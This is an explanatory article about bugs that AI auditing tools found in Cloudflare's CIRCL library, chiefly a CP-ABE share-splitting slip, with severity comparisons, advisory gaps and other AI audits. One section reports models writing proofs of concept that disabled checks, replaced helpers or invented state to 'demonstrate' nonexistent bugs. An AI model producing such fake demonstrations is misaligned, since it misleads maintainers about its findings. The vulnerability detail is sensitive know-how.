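It should also keep Carol out if she teams up with Dave, who works in finance in Germany. Together they have both attributes in the AND condition, but neither has both alone. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Cloudflare's use of CP-ABE, calls this requirement collusion resistance. In the scheme it describes, the authority works a fresh random number into each person's key, so parts of Carol's key can't be combined with parts of Dave's.

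The cryptographers Tomida, Kawahara and Nishimaki designed the scheme, and the package name `tkn20` combines their initials with the year 2020. Ladd and colleagues chose it because no other fully described scheme met all their requirements. It supports AND, OR and NOT, accepts any text as an attribute, lets a policy use the same attribute more than once, and has a strong security proof.

### From a policy to shares

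CIRCL turns a policy into a tree of gates, with the attributes as its leaves. In the example, an AND gate joins `location: usa` and `department: finance`, and an OR gate joins the result to `role: admin`. Every gate has two inputs and one output. Cloudflare's *tkn* (2024), the documentation for this part of the code, labels them `In0`, `In1` and `Out`.

There are no NOT gates, because CIRCL moves each NOT down to the attributes. "Not (Russia or the US)" becomes "not Russia, and not the US", so a policy written with OR can end up with an AND gate.

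To encrypt a message, CIRCL picks a random secret and derives from it the key that protects the message. It then shares the secret down the tree, starting at the top:

- At an OR gate, both inputs get a copy of the value, since either should be enough.
- At an AND gate, one input gets a random number and the other gets the rest of the value, the simple two-way split introduced earlier.

Suppose the secret is again 7. The OR gate gives 7 to `role: admin` and 7 to the AND gate, which splits it into 52 for `location: usa` and −45 for `department: finance`. Bob gets 7 directly. Alice adds her two shares and also gets 7. Carol has only the 52, so she can't recover the 7.

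The real shares are grids of very large numbers. CIRCL masks each share in the ciphertext so that only a key with a matching attribute can use it. Even Alice never sees her shares as plain numbers. Her software combines them in the exponents, much as threshold RSA does, using the same pairing operation as BLS signatures.

### What CIRCL did at an AND gate

CIRCL's code for an AND gate had three steps. It put a random number in `In0`, put zero in `In1`, and then replaced `In0` with the gate's value minus `In1`. In the example, the last step calculates $7 - 0 = 7$ and overwrites the 52. `location: usa` ends up with the whole secret and `department: finance` with nothing:

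$$\text{correct: } 52 + (-45) = 7 \qquad\qquad \text{CIRCL: } 7 + 0 = 7.$$

An AND gate shared in this way depends only on its first condition. Carol meets that condition, so her one share is now the secret itself. Dave's share is 0, which is useless to him, but he would have had the secret if the policy had listed the department before the location.

Ladd and colleagues write the two shares of a secret $s$ in a form that makes the fault easy to see:

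$$\lambda_1 = s + v, \qquad \lambda_2 = -v.$$

The shares add up to $s$ for any $v$, but they hide $s$ only if $v$ is random. CIRCL's code in effect always chose $v = 0$.

### Why nobody noticed

Alice could still decrypt, because 7 and 0 add up to 7, just as 52 and −45 do. Her software adds the shares without checking how the sender split the secret, so a test in which an authorized user opens a file would have passed.

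CIRCL had a test that decryption fails when a required attribute is missing, although a reader on Hacker News thought it didn't and compared this to never testing a login page with a wrong password. The test is the example in the package's documentation, which encrypts a message for doctors in the US, tries to decrypt it with the key of a doctor in Croatia, and reports a failure if decryption succeeds. Go runs examples of this kind along with a package's other tests.

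The Croatian doctor met the first condition of an AND policy, so this example seems like it should have exposed the bug. As Ladd and colleagues describe it, the software first checks whether the key's attributes satisfy the policy, and stops if they do not. This check uses the policy's logic and ignores the shares, so it would have rejected the Croatian doctor whether or not the shares were sound, which is probably why the bug went unnoticed. But the check runs on the recipient's own computer, so it cannot keep a message secret. Secrecy depends on the shares, which the example never tested.

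Another commenter replied that a general test of the sharing scheme is harder to write than it sounds, though a careful look at some example shares should have revealed the problem. A simple test would have been enough to catch this bug, since an AND gate that gives one of its inputs a share of exactly zero is plainly wrong.

### Why the fault affected every policy

CIRCL added an AND gate of its own to every policy, as part of a measure meant to strengthen the encryption, so the bug affected even policies written without one. If it hadn't, policies with no AND gate should have been safe, and an unauthorized reader would still have needed the right attribute to decrypt under the others.

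The basic scheme protects messages from someone who only collects ciphertexts. A stronger standard, security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, also covers someone who alters ciphertexts and learns from what happens when recipients try to decrypt them. To meet it, Cloudflare used a method called the Boneh–Katz transform, which adds several steps to encryption:

1. The sender's software picks a random value for the message and hashes it. The result is a public tag.
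2. It adds the tag to the policy as an extra condition, joined to the original policy by an AND gate.
3. It encrypts the message and the random value together under this longer policy.
4. It hashes the random value in a second way to get another key, and uses that key to calculate an authentication code for the ciphertext.

The recipient's software decrypts the message, recovers the random value, and checks it against both the tag and the authentication code. If someone has altered the ciphertext, the checks fail.

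Every authorized reader's key must satisfy the tag condition, but each message has a different tag that the authority cannot know in advance. The authority therefore puts a wildcard, which matches any tag, in every key it issues. Ladd and colleagues use wildcards only for this purpose, because a wildcard satisfies its condition whatever value the policy requires.

In a correct implementation, this is harmless. Everyone can use the tag's share, but that share is a random number, and only people who satisfy the original policy can get the other share. In CIRCL, the tag was the first input of the new AND gate, so it received the whole secret. As zkSecurity points out, every key could then recover the message key from that one leaf, regardless of the policy.

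Here is the complete tree for the example, with a secret of 7. In the correct version, the new outer gate uses the random number 30 and the inner AND gate uses 52.

| Part of the tree | Correct share | CIRCL's share before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, which every key matches | 30 | 7 |
| Original policy as a whole | −23 | 0 |
| `role: admin` | −23 | 0 |
| `location: usa` | 52 | 0 |
| `department: finance` | −75 | 0 |

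With the correct shares, Bob gets 7 by adding 30 and −23, and Alice gets 7 by adding 30, 52 and −75. Carol has only 30 and 52, which do not let her recover 7. With CIRCL's shares, all three get 7 from the tag alone.

The last column contains zeros because the outer gate passed zero to the original policy, and every gate below could only pass zero on. The sender's policy, however long, therefore had no influence on who could recover the secret. Even a policy consisting only of `role: admin`, with no AND of its own, failed in the same way.

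Developers using the package's normal functions could not avoid the extra gate. Those functions are in Cloudflare's *tkn20.go*, and in an older copy of that file, encryption, key generation and decryption all use the strengthened version, with no option to turn it off.

Exploiting the bug still required a key from the right authority, because without one even the tag's share stays masked. This limit is fairly weak in practice. Organizations use CP-ABE mainly so that they can give the same ciphertext to many key holders and rely on the policy to control who can read it, and the bug let any of those key holders read it.

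### The fix

Cloudflare corrected the last of the three steps, so the code now leaves the random number in `In0` and sets `In1` to the gate's value minus `In0`. With a value of 7 and a random number of 52, `In1` is now correctly set to −45.

Judging by the repair, whoever wrote the code probably created the zero in `In1` to hold a result, then swapped the two names in the line that was meant to fill it. Go code for large-number arithmetic often creates an empty variable, which equals zero, before storing a result in it. The swapped version is also valid code, and its shares still add up to the right total.

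The same commit includes a regression test, as the reader on Hacker News noticed. Developers add such a test after fixing a bug to catch any later change that brings it back.

### How zkao found it

zkao found the faulty line behind this last of the seven bugs, but zkSecurity was more impressed that it applied enough knowledge of CP-ABE to work out the consequences. The firm says many language models would find the mistake but label it as only a matter of "defense-in-depth" or "code hygiene", which could lead developers to ignore it.

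The firm published no comparison to support this claim. It does not name the models, say how many times it tried them, or show any of their answers. It also does not say whether Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3, which had searched the library earlier, flagged the line but understated its severity. Such reports would have been good evidence for the claim.

The claim is still plausible. A model that checks whether the two shares add up will find that they do. To see the full impact, it has to connect the sharing code with the Boneh–Katz transform, the position of the tag in the new gate, and the wildcard in every key. But it could recognize a serious problem without most of that. An AND gate that one condition can satisfy is a failure of access control even without the outer gate, so a model that called it untidy code would have misunderstood the gate's purpose.

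### Where Cloudflare uses the scheme

Cloudflare built its CP-ABE code for a product that controls where its servers can use customers' private keys. Cloudflare's servers answer encrypted web connections for customers' websites, so they need each site's private TLS key, which proves the site's identity to visitors. Some customers want to limit where their key can be used. *Inside Geo Key Manager v2* (Cloudflare, 2023) gives the example of a European bank that wants its key to stay within the EU.

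This was difficult because Cloudflare copies the same database to every machine in its network, which has more than 400 data centers according to Ladd and colleagues. Sending different keys to different machines would have meant redesigning the database. Requiring a central server to approve each use of a key would have slowed connections, and a fault in that server could have stopped them. Encrypting the bank's key separately for every permitted data center would have meant 200 encrypted copies of one key, since there were 200 data centers in the EU.

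With CP-ABE, every machine can store the same ciphertext. A machine in Paris has a key with the attributes `country: FR` and `region: EU`, so it can decrypt the bank's TLS key. A machine in New York cannot, and forwards the connection to the nearest data center that can.

Cloudflare sells this as Geo Key Manager v2 and calls the underlying system Portunus. It announced a closed beta in December 2022. During a sample week that month, Portunus and its predecessor together handled about 100,000 requests per second.

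Few of those requests involved attribute-based encryption directly, because it is slow. In a deliberately demanding test with 50 attributes, Ladd and colleagues measured about 30 milliseconds to decrypt a short message, compared with 0.046 milliseconds for X25519, a common elliptic-curve method. Portunus therefore creates an X25519 key pair for each policy and uses CP-ABE only to encrypt the private key, called the policy key. One policy key can decrypt the TLS keys of many customers who chose the same policy, and machines keep decrypted policy keys in memory.

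#### Did the bug affect production?

Cloudflare does not appear to have said publicly whether the bug affected Portunus. Ladd and colleagues wrote in 2023 that CIRCL contains the code for the scheme they deployed in Portunus, but the faulty line may have been added later. It is also unclear which version of the code Portunus was running in 2026.

The critical rating does not show whether the bug exposed a live service, because a bug that defeats the entire purpose of an encryption package could receive that rating either way.

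If Portunus did run the faulty code, the main danger would have been a break-in. Ladd and colleagues designed the system so that an attacker who took over several machines and read the whole database of encrypted keys would get only the TLS keys those machines were allowed to decrypt. With the bug, the policies would not have enforced this limit.

The bug would probably have gone unnoticed in normal operation, because the machine in New York would still have checked the bank's policy, found that it did not qualify, and forwarded the connection.

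### Messages encrypted before the fix

The corrected code can still decrypt messages that the old code encrypted because, as zkSecurity explains, the old shares add up to the right secret. Developers can therefore upgrade without converting their stored data, some of which may be several years old. Cloudflare also kept files in the previous format readable when it changed the ciphertext format in version 1.3.8.

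Upgrading does not repair old messages, however. zkSecurity does not discuss this, but it follows from how the scheme works. CIRCL chooses the shares when it encrypts a message, and they remain part of the ciphertext, so the fix changes only the shares of new messages. A message encrypted with the faulty code still has its whole secret in the tag's share, and anyone with a copy and any key from the same authority can still read it.

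The owner would have to encrypt the file again with the corrected code and delete every old copy. That may be impossible if the organization has distributed the file widely, relying on the policy to protect it. Replacing the master key and everyone's personal keys would not protect the old copies, because people could have kept their old keys. If the file contains a password or another secret that the owner can change, changing it is safer.

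A system built like Portunus would have less to re-encrypt, because it uses CP-ABE only for the policy keys, and many customers share each one. Cloudflare's existing procedure for replacing its master keys already has the central authority re-encrypt every policy key. Running it with the corrected library would give each policy key a sound ciphertext.

But it would not change the policy keys. Ladd and colleagues warn that an attacker who already has a policy key can also decrypt TLS keys that customers upload later under the same policy, until Cloudflare creates a new policy key. If someone had used the bug to obtain a policy key, Cloudflare would have to replace it, and customers who relied on it would need new TLS keys. zkSecurity does not report that anyone exploited the bug.

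## How serious the bugs were, and for whom

The CP-ABE bug is one of only two that the AI and Cloudflare rated the same. The other is the HPKE bug, which both rated medium. Of the remaining five, the AI rated four higher than Cloudflare did and one lower.

| Bug | AI | Cloudflare | AI compared with Cloudflare | Reported reason for Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold RSA, key shares | Critical | Low | Three levels higher | The conditions seldom occur |
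| 2. DLEQ, challenge length | High | Low | Two levels higher | Little or no effect on Cloudflare's services |
| 4. DLEQ, minus sign | High | Low | Two levels higher | The attack is complicated |
| 6. Threshold RSA, combining | High | Medium | One level higher | None given |
| 5. HPKE | Medium | Medium | Same | None given |
| 7. CP-ABE | Critical | Critical | Same | None given |
| 3. BLS | Medium | High | One level lower | None given |

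All of this comes from zkSecurity, and the reason for bug 2 is the firm's interpretation. The firm concludes that the AI is "bad at severity, and bad in an asymmetric way", because it mostly erred by rating bugs too high.

A maintainer could not have corrected for this by lowering every AI rating a level or two, because the AI also put the bugs in the wrong order. Among the six bugs that the general models found, the AI and Cloudflare each rated one bug above the other in eight pairs, and they disagreed about which was worse in all eight. A maintainer who worked down from the AI's highest rating would have dealt with all four threshold RSA and DLEQ bugs before reaching the BLS forgery, which Cloudflare considered the most serious of the six.

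Opus 4.6 found five of the six bugs, and all five of its severity ratings differ from Cloudflare's. GPT-5.3 and zkao each agreed with Cloudflare on the one bug they found, but six bugs are too few to show which of the three rates severity best.

The published bugs may also be an unrepresentative sample. zkSecurity has not said which of CIRCL's candidate findings its staff checked first. If they started with those the AI rated highest, real bugs that it underrated would be more likely to still be awaiting review, and the published ratings would look too high on average.

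### Damage and likelihood

zkSecurity gives both sides' reasons for their ratings of bugs 1 and 4. The AI rated bug 1 critical because it produces wrong key shares, and bug 4 high because it breaks soundness. These reasons concern the damage, while Cloudflare's reasons, unlikely conditions and a complicated attack, concern how probable the damage is. The two sides could therefore have understood the bugs in the same way and still rated them differently.

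zkSecurity's working hypothesis is that severity is hard to judge in a library like CIRCL because it depends on "downstream callers", the programs that use the library, and the model cannot see them. This is probably part of the explanation for bug 1. The model could have calculated from the code alone which thresholds and group sizes trigger the bug. But it had no way to know how many organizations use them. The hypothesis fits the BLS bug less well, since there the specification would have corrected the model's mistake.

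People have the same problem, of course. Neither zkSecurity nor Cloudflare can see every program that uses a public library.

zkSecurity proposes two remedies. One is a consistent severity matrix, a table that fixes the rating for each combination of factors, typically damage and likelihood. A flaw that could do severe damage might be rated critical if it is easy to trigger, but only medium if triggering it takes unusual conditions. An AI that had to use such a table could not have rated bug 1 without estimating how likely it was to be triggered. The other remedy is an explicit threat-modelling step, in which the AI considers the whole system before it rates a flaw in one function. The firm has not published results for either.

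In the meantime, zkSecurity relies on zkao's configuration file, `zkao.md`. The file suits a company auditing its own product, but it is less helpful for the maintainers of a library, who would have to describe the needs of users they don't know.

zkSecurity also says that zkao consistently produces proofs of concept, which reduces false positives. A proof of concept can show that a bug is real, but it is little help in judging how many programs the bug endangers. For now, the firm leaves severity to people.

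### What Cloudflare's ratings measure

Cloudflare rated the bugs under its bounty program, which, according to zkSecurity, considers whether a flaw affects Cloudflare's live services. That is a reasonable way for a company to value a report, but the same bug may matter much more to another user of the library.

Bug 2 completely breaks the soundness of the proofs, yet Cloudflare rated it low. zkSecurity takes the low rating to mean only that Cloudflare's services do not use the affected code, or that the bug has limited impact on them. A company that relied on these proofs to catch dishonest participants would have had good reason to rate the bug high, as the AI did. But the critical CP-ABE bug did not affect programs that used CIRCL only for post-quantum signatures.

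This weakens zkSecurity's claim that the AI usually overrates bugs, because that claim treats Cloudflare's ratings as correct. The firm acknowledges the problem by putting "ground truths" in quotation marks.

For a general-purpose library, "critical" still looks too high for bug 1, which requires unusual settings and mainly stops a group from signing. "High" is easy to defend for bug 2 but more doubtful for bug 4, which endangered only programs that accept negative numbers. The AI clearly underrated the BLS bug, though zkSecurity's staff and Cloudflare also disagreed about its severity.

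### CVE-2026-1229: one bug, scored 2.9 and 9.8

An earlier CIRCL bug, unconnected with zkSecurity's audit, shows how far apart organizations can be. Guido Vranken found it, and Cloudflare published it on 24 February 2026 as CVE-2026-1229. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.)

The bug made a function for the elliptic curve P-384 return a wrong result for certain inputs. Judging by the titles of Cloudflare's code changes, the function mishandled adding a point to itself. The usual formula for adding two different points divides by the difference between their coordinates, so it fails when the points are the same and the difference is zero. Cloudflare switched to "complete" formulas, which work for every pair of points. It said the bug did not affect key exchange or ECDSA signing on the curve.

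*CVE-2026-1229 (GCVE-0-2026-1229)* (2026), a record kept by a Luxembourg incident-response centre that happens also to be called CIRCL, includes two scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Cloudflare gave the bug 2.9, or low. The 9.8, or critical, came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs. The two organizations answered several of the system's questions differently:

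| Question | Cloudflare | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone attack over a network? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the attacker need an account or a user's help? | No | No |
| How complex is the attack? | High | Low |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | Low | High |
| How much integrity is lost? | Low | High |
| How much availability is lost? | Low | High |
| CVSS version | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Score | 2.9 (Low) | 9.8 (Critical) |

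Some of the gap comes from the different versions. With Cloudflare's answers from this table, the version 3.1 formula gives 5.6, which is medium. Cloudflare had also recorded that the only known exploit was a proof of concept, which lowers a version 4.0 score. The rest of the gap, from 5.6 to 9.8, comes entirely from different judgements about how hard the attack is and how much harm it does.

The record does not include NVD's reasons. Perhaps its analysts assume the worst when a description does not rule it out. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2026) reports 69.1% agreement between its scores and those of VulDB, another organization that assigns CVE numbers. For one flaw, NVD raised the confidentiality impact from low to high because it found "no limiting factors for confidentiality" in the description. Cloudflare's description of the P-384 bug likewise includes almost no information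 about what an attacker could gain.

Other organizations chose ratings in between or agreed with Cloudflare. The Linux company SUSE rated the bug "important" and Ubuntu rated it medium, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-1229* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1229 golang-github-cloudflare-circl* (2026), a tracking entry for the Fedora distribution, rates it low. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation and judged that an attacker could not automate the attack, though Cloudflare had said it could be automated.

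A score of 9.8 is hard to justify from the published description, which mentions only wrong results for specific inputs. A score that high implies an easy attack that does severe harm. Releasealert.dev, a site that tracks software releases, shows the 9.8, while OSV's *CVE-2026-1229* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, shows the 2.9. A developer's first impression of the bug could therefore depend on which site they open.

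Low and critical are as far apart as Cloudflare's and the AI's ratings of bug 1. But NVD's analysts probably had less information than the AI, which had the source code. They may have seen little more than a short description.

### Which release contained the fixes

The P-384 fix came out in January in version 1.6.3, which Debian packaged on 23 January. Cloudflare did not announce the bug until late February.

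Version 1.6.3 almost certainly contains none of the seven fixes from zkSecurity's audit. An automatic upgrade request on GitHub (2026) lists the changes between 1.6.2 and 1.6.3, and the seven commits that contain the fixes are not among them. The notes for 1.6.2 list only post-quantum algorithms and a test on WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers.

Cloudflare then apparently released no new version for about five months. DepScope's *github.com/cloudflare/circl*, a page that rates software packages, listed 19 versions when 1.6.3 was the latest, and releasealert.dev still listed 19 in June. Version 1.6.4 reached Debian on 30 June. The fix for the BLS bug had been in CIRCL's public source code since mid-April at the latest, so for around eleven weeks anyone could read the fix while users of the numbered releases still had the bug.

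zkSecurity does not say which release first contained each fix. Version 1.6.4 is the earliest realistic candidate, but some of the fixes may have come later. Version 1.6.5 is a safer choice. It reached Debian a month after zkSecurity reported that all seven fixes were in the source code, so it very probably includes them all. GitHub's page for each commit shows the releases that contain it.

The fix for bug 2 breaks existing programs, but developers would not have learned this from the version number. Cloudflare's policy is to raise the first number for breaking changes and the last for bug fixes. If the fix came out in 1.6.4 or 1.6.5, it had a version number normally used for routine bug fixes.

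### Why an advisory matters

None of the seven bugs appears to have received a CVE number or a GitHub security advisory. Exploit Intel's mid-August list, *Cloudflare Vulnerabilities and Affected Products*, has only one CIRCL entry for 2026, CVE-2026-1229. GitLab's August list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include any of the seven either.

Low severity can't be the whole explanation, since Cloudflare issued an advisory for the P-384 bug, which it scored at 2.9, and had earlier issued one for a low-severity bug in the curve FourQ. It also published CVEs for other products in July, the month of zkSecurity's report. Advisories can take time. Cloudflare reserved the CVE number for the P-384 bug on 20 January and published the details five weeks later. But by mid-August, the BLS fix was already four months old.

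Many developers depend on advisories without reading them. GitHub's tool Dependabot watches the libraries that a project uses and opens a request to upgrade when an advisory affects one of them. The requests for CIRCL that ecosyste.ms lists include one in a Mozilla project and one in Istio, a networking project. Dependabot can also propose ordinary new releases, but only in projects whose developers have set it up to do so.

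The timing of several requests to upgrade CIRCL suggests that an advisory triggered them. GitHub finished reviewing the FourQ advisory at 21:18 UTC on 10 June 2025, according to OSV's *GHSA-2x5j-vhc8-9cwm* (2025). Fifteen minutes later, Dependabot opened a request for one project to upgrade to the corrected version, which had been available since April (ecosyste.ms' *build* (2025) preserves the request).

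The same happened with the P-384 bug. Version 1.6.3 had been out for about a month when Cloudflare published the advisory, and Dependabot opened upgrade requests in at least two projects the next day. One project accepted the upgrade automatically within hours. It used CIRCL only through another package, so its developers may not have known they had it. The other project waited until 1 June (GitHub, 2026).

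Advisories also spread from one database to the next. Two days after Cloudflare's announcement, Go (2026) added an entry to the programming language's vulnerability database, based on the GitHub advisory. OSV now links CVE-2026-1229, which Cloudflare scored at 2.9, to more than 1,100 notices from Linux distributions and other organizations that package software. The CP-ABE bug, which Cloudflare rated critical, appears to have led to none.

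A security checker can also give false reassurance when there is no advisory. In May, DepScope described version 1.6.3 as "safe to use", with no known vulnerabilities and full marks for security, although that version almost certainly contained all seven bugs.

An advisory would not have guaranteed a quick upgrade. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-1229* (2026) still listed four releases as "Needs evaluation" in May, almost three months after the P-384 announcement. Red Hat's entry for Fedora was still marked as new in July, though both organizations were at least tracking the bug.

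Developers had to check for themselves whether their program, or any package it depended on, used one of the five components affected by the seven bugs, and then upgrade to a release with the relevant commits. A tool that upgraded CIRCL for other reasons might have brought in the fixes without anyone noticing. Upgrading alone would not have been enough for a signing group with wrong key shares or for anyone with files encrypted under the faulty CP-ABE code.

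## What the bugs have in common, and how other AI audits compare

CIRCL's seven bugs fall into three groups by cause. Bugs 1 and 6, in threshold RSA, come from number types that could not hold the results. Bugs 2, 3 and 4 come from checks that CIRCL omitted or left to someone else. The prover chose the length of the challenge, nobody compared the messages in a batch, and the hash accepted numbers outside the proper range. Bugs 5 and 7 are mistakes in a line or two of code. One has vertical bars in place of commas, and the other puts a result in the wrong variable.

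The groups overlap, since the slip in bug 5 also disabled a check. For testing, it matters more whether honest users would have noticed a bug. The threshold RSA bugs stopped some groups of honest signers from signing, while honest use worked normally with the other five.

| Bug | Cause | Did valid use work? | A test that would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold RSA, key shares | Number types | Not in some large groups | Compare the shares with a `big.Int` calculation for large groups |
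| 6. Threshold RSA, combining | Number types, early division | Only for some sets of signers | Every permitted set of members must be able to sign |
| 2. DLEQ, challenge length | Check left to the prover | Yes | A proof with an 8-bit challenge must fail |
| 3. BLS | Missing check | Yes | A batch with a repeated message must fail |
| 4. DLEQ, minus sign | Missing check | Yes | A proof must fail if one number changes sign |
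| 5. HPKE | Slip | Yes | Pre-shared-key mode without a key must return an error |
| 7. CP-ABE | Slip | Yes | Splitting a secret twice at an AND gate must give different shares |

### What the tests would have needed

Most tests give a program valid input and check the output. This was the right approach for threshold RSA, but CIRCL needed to test more inputs. More valid inputs would not have exposed the other five bugs, which appear only when the code accepts something it should reject. A negative test checks for this by giving the code such an input and expecting a rejection.

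Google's tests for HPKE in its Tink library are a typical example. They lengthen, shorten, empty or flip part of a valid ciphertext, then do the same to the context information. Decryption must fail in all eight cases. Such tests are worthwhile, but they would not have exposed CIRCL's HPKE bug, which occurred during setup, before there was any ciphertext to alter.

A negative test can also check the wrong layer of the code. The Croatian doctor example in Cloudflare's *package tkn20* includes three negative tests, but correct policy logic alone was enough to pass them all.

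Bug 2 was even harder to test for. The old verification function had no parameter for the challenge length the verifier wanted, so a tester could not have required 128 bits. Anyone who tried to write that test would have found the design fault.

In a property test, the programmer states a rule and the computer checks it on many generated inputs. Testing the rule "every permitted set of members can sign" would have exposed bug 6 within a few attempts. The same test would have missed bug 1 if the generator produced only small groups, because the bug doesn't affect groups of 14 or fewer members at any threshold. (The largest power such a group needs is $14^{13}$, which is below $2^{53}$.) The generator would also have to repeat a message deliberately to test for bug 3, because random messages are almost never equal.

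For CP-ABE, the rule could be that splitting the same secret twice at an AND gate must give different shares. CIRCL's old code gave the same shares every time.

Chaliasos recommends property tests for cryptographic code, along with differential tests, which run two implementations on the same input and compare the results. Comparing the share calculation with a slow but simple version would have exposed bug 1. He notes that AI has made tests easier to write, but that choosing the right properties is still hard. The CIRCL bugs support this, because each rule in the table looks obvious only after someone has described the bug.

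### OpenVM: one critical bug in a connected system

zkSecurity's next published audit was of OpenVM, a zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine). A zkVM runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The firm scanned OpenVM in about March 2026 with general models, with and without skills, and repeated the scans when new models came out. According to Chaliasos and Pham, the models' observations were all valid and the models confidently rated several of them critical or high, but none was exploitable.

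The firm then ran zkao, breaking its own rule of using it only where a general model had already found a real bug. After more than nine and a half hours, zkao returned many findings. The staff skimmed them, and one stood out. They have not described the rest, so zkao found at least one bug and may have found more.

The bug was in a library for programs that run inside the zkVM, and did not affect OpenVM's own proof system. It concerned pairings, the operation behind BLS signatures. Calculating a pairing check in full takes a lot of computation inside a proof, so OpenVM let the prover do the difficult part elsewhere and supply the results as hints. The code then tested an equation containing those hints, which took much less computation. The test is reliable only if one of the hints belongs to a restricted set of numbers, and OpenVM did not check this. A dishonest prover could therefore choose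 a hint that made a false statement pass.

zkao and OpenVM's maintainers both rated the bug critical. The repair, released in version 1.6.0, tests whether three numbers are zero.

This is the same kind of mistake as CIRCL's bug 2, where the verifier relied on a number that the prover controlled. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that Trail of Bits found another example in the Miden zkVM, where an unchecked input from the prover would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. Over six months, the team's AI agents built a decompiler, an analysis engine and a formal model of the virtual machine, and these tools found the problem.

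Chaliasos and Pham attribute the general models' failure on OpenVM to its structure. In a library like CIRCL, a helper agent can read one primitive and report its bugs. In a zkVM, two parts that are each secure can be insecure together, so a helper has to report what its part assumes and what it expects other parts to do. This description must be detailed enough to include what causes the bug, but short enough for the main agent to hold all the descriptions at once.

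The explanation is sensible, but the bug that zkao found is weak evidence for it. The missing check was in the pairing library, and the rule it violated comes from a research paper on faster pairing checks. A helper with that folder and the paper would have had most of what it needed to find the bug. Comparing code with the literature, as zkao does, may have mattered more here than its ability to connect distant parts of a system. zkao also had many hours to search, and the firm does not say how long the general models had.

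### bron-crypto: thirty findings and four simple mistakes

The third audit covered bron-crypto, a Go library from the wallet company Bron Labs that is mainly for groups that hold keys jointly. Like CIRCL, it consists of separate parts, and the general models did well on it. They produced 30 findings, of which zkSecurity wrote up four. Bron Labs fixed the other 26 before zkSecurity could validate them, so they were not necessarily false positives.

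The most serious of the four was in threshold signing. Each member's key share consists of two pieces, and the software should have stored, in encrypted form, three times the first piece plus the second. Instead, it stored the first plus three times the second, which could make signing fail. For example, if the pieces were 4 and 5, the correct share would be 17, but the software would store 19.

Two others were equally simple. A function that checks whether a point lies on an elliptic curve returned the opposite of the correct answer, and a function meant to test for zero tested for one instead. The fourth bug made a hash function discard earlier parts of a message whenever a program added more.

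zkSecurity calls these "essentially 'typo' bugs" that popular tools can find even with older models. That says little about how dangerous such bugs can be. CIRCL's critical CP-ABE bug was also a mix-up of two names in one line, and it was harder to notice than Bron's because the total was still right.

All four Bron bugs caused failures in valid use, unlike most of the CIRCL bugs. Running the zero test on zero would have exposed one of them, but apparently nobody had tried. Three of the four were in code that the library's own protocols did not use or could not reach in practice. An AI reads such code as readily as the rest, so it can find bugs there before anyone runs the code.

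### Proofs of concept that prove nothing

Chaliasos and Pham tried using proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate a bug, as an early form of automatic triage for AI findings. Such a program should run only if the bug is real, but the models were very good at writing programs that seemed to demonstrate nonexistent bugs. Some of these programs replaced the library's helper functions, switched off checks or started from an invented state. Checking them took longer than triaging the original reports.

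A real bug can also come with a poor demonstration. In the aid-distribution audit, zkao correctly reported that a function issued aid in bulk without checking who had called it, but its demonstration program never completed a transaction. According to zkSecurity, the program mostly searched the compiled code for certain text, which showed little that the source code had not already shown.

The firm then built a tool, cheatVM, that lets zkao test complete transactions. The new proof of concept also included a control, in which the same unauthorized account tried to issue aid directly and the system rejected the attempt. The control ruled out the possibility that the demonstration had succeeded only because the test setup let any account issue aid.

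However, a maintainer can't reject every proof of concept that bypasses a check. A demonstration of CIRCL's CP-ABE bug has to bypass the policy check on the recipient's computer, which is legitimate because a real attacker controls that computer. But a program that replaced the verifier would not demonstrate the BLS bug. The reviewer has to understand the cryptography well enough to know which parts of the system an attacker could change.

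### AISLE's twelve OpenSSL vulnerabilities

There is more public evidence about AISLE's work on OpenSSL, a cryptography library that secures a large share of internet traffic and that experts have reviewed for decades. AISLE sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities and began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE had found all of them. One was high severity, one moderate and ten low. Some dated back to 1998.

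OpenSSL also used AISLE's fixes for five of the twelve. AISLE reported six more problems early enough for the maintainers to fix them before the code was released.

Most of these bugs differ in kind from CIRCL's. Going by AISLE's descriptions, ten of the twelve crash the program, corrupt its memory or use too much of it. OpenSSL is written in C, which leaves memory management to the programmer, while Go prevents most such errors. The other two, a silent truncation affecting post-quantum signatures and a flaw in an encryption mode, are more like the bugs zkSecurity found.

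Bugs that cause a crash are easier to confirm than CIRCL's were. A crash is hard to misinterpret, provided the test uses the real library and an input that an attacker could supply. CIRCL's bugs made the library return a wrong number or accept something it should have rejected, without crashing, so a reviewer had to know the right answer first.

The OpenSSL result is stronger evidence that AI can find flaws that experts have missed, because far more people had examined OpenSSL's code than CIRCL's experimental packages. OpenSSL also gave each flaw a CVE number and published who found it. Its *Vulnerabilities 3.6* page credits the moderate flaw to two AISLE researchers and to Hamza, of another organization, Metadust, so AISLE shares the credit for one of the flaws behind its headline, "12 out of 12".

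People also checked the findings of AISLE's system. AI Magazine's *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery* quotes AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, as saying that the research team validated all twelve. AISLE's announcement does not give the number of candidates the team rejected, so the system's precision is unknown, as is the CIRCL audit's.

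### Do repeated runs find more bugs?

zkSecurity has given two answers to this question. When it launched zkao in February 2026, zkSecurity wrote that "a single scan is a coin flip" and that running more scans keeps adding coverage. Its evidence was an experiment by the researcher Sean Heelan, who had OpenAI's o3 model search part of the Linux kernel for a known flaw. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs.

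zkSecurity wrote in the bron-crypto report of 22 July that repeated runs with the same model and a similar prompt soon converge on roughly the same bugs, and that after a few runs, further runs find nothing new. Two days later, the firm repeated the coin-flip comparison when it announced zkao 2.0. The announcement also introduced credits that customers spend on each scan, so the firm now has a direct financial interest in the February answer.

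Both answers could be true of different bugs. If a run has probability $p$ of finding a particular bug, and the runs are independent, the probability of finding it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

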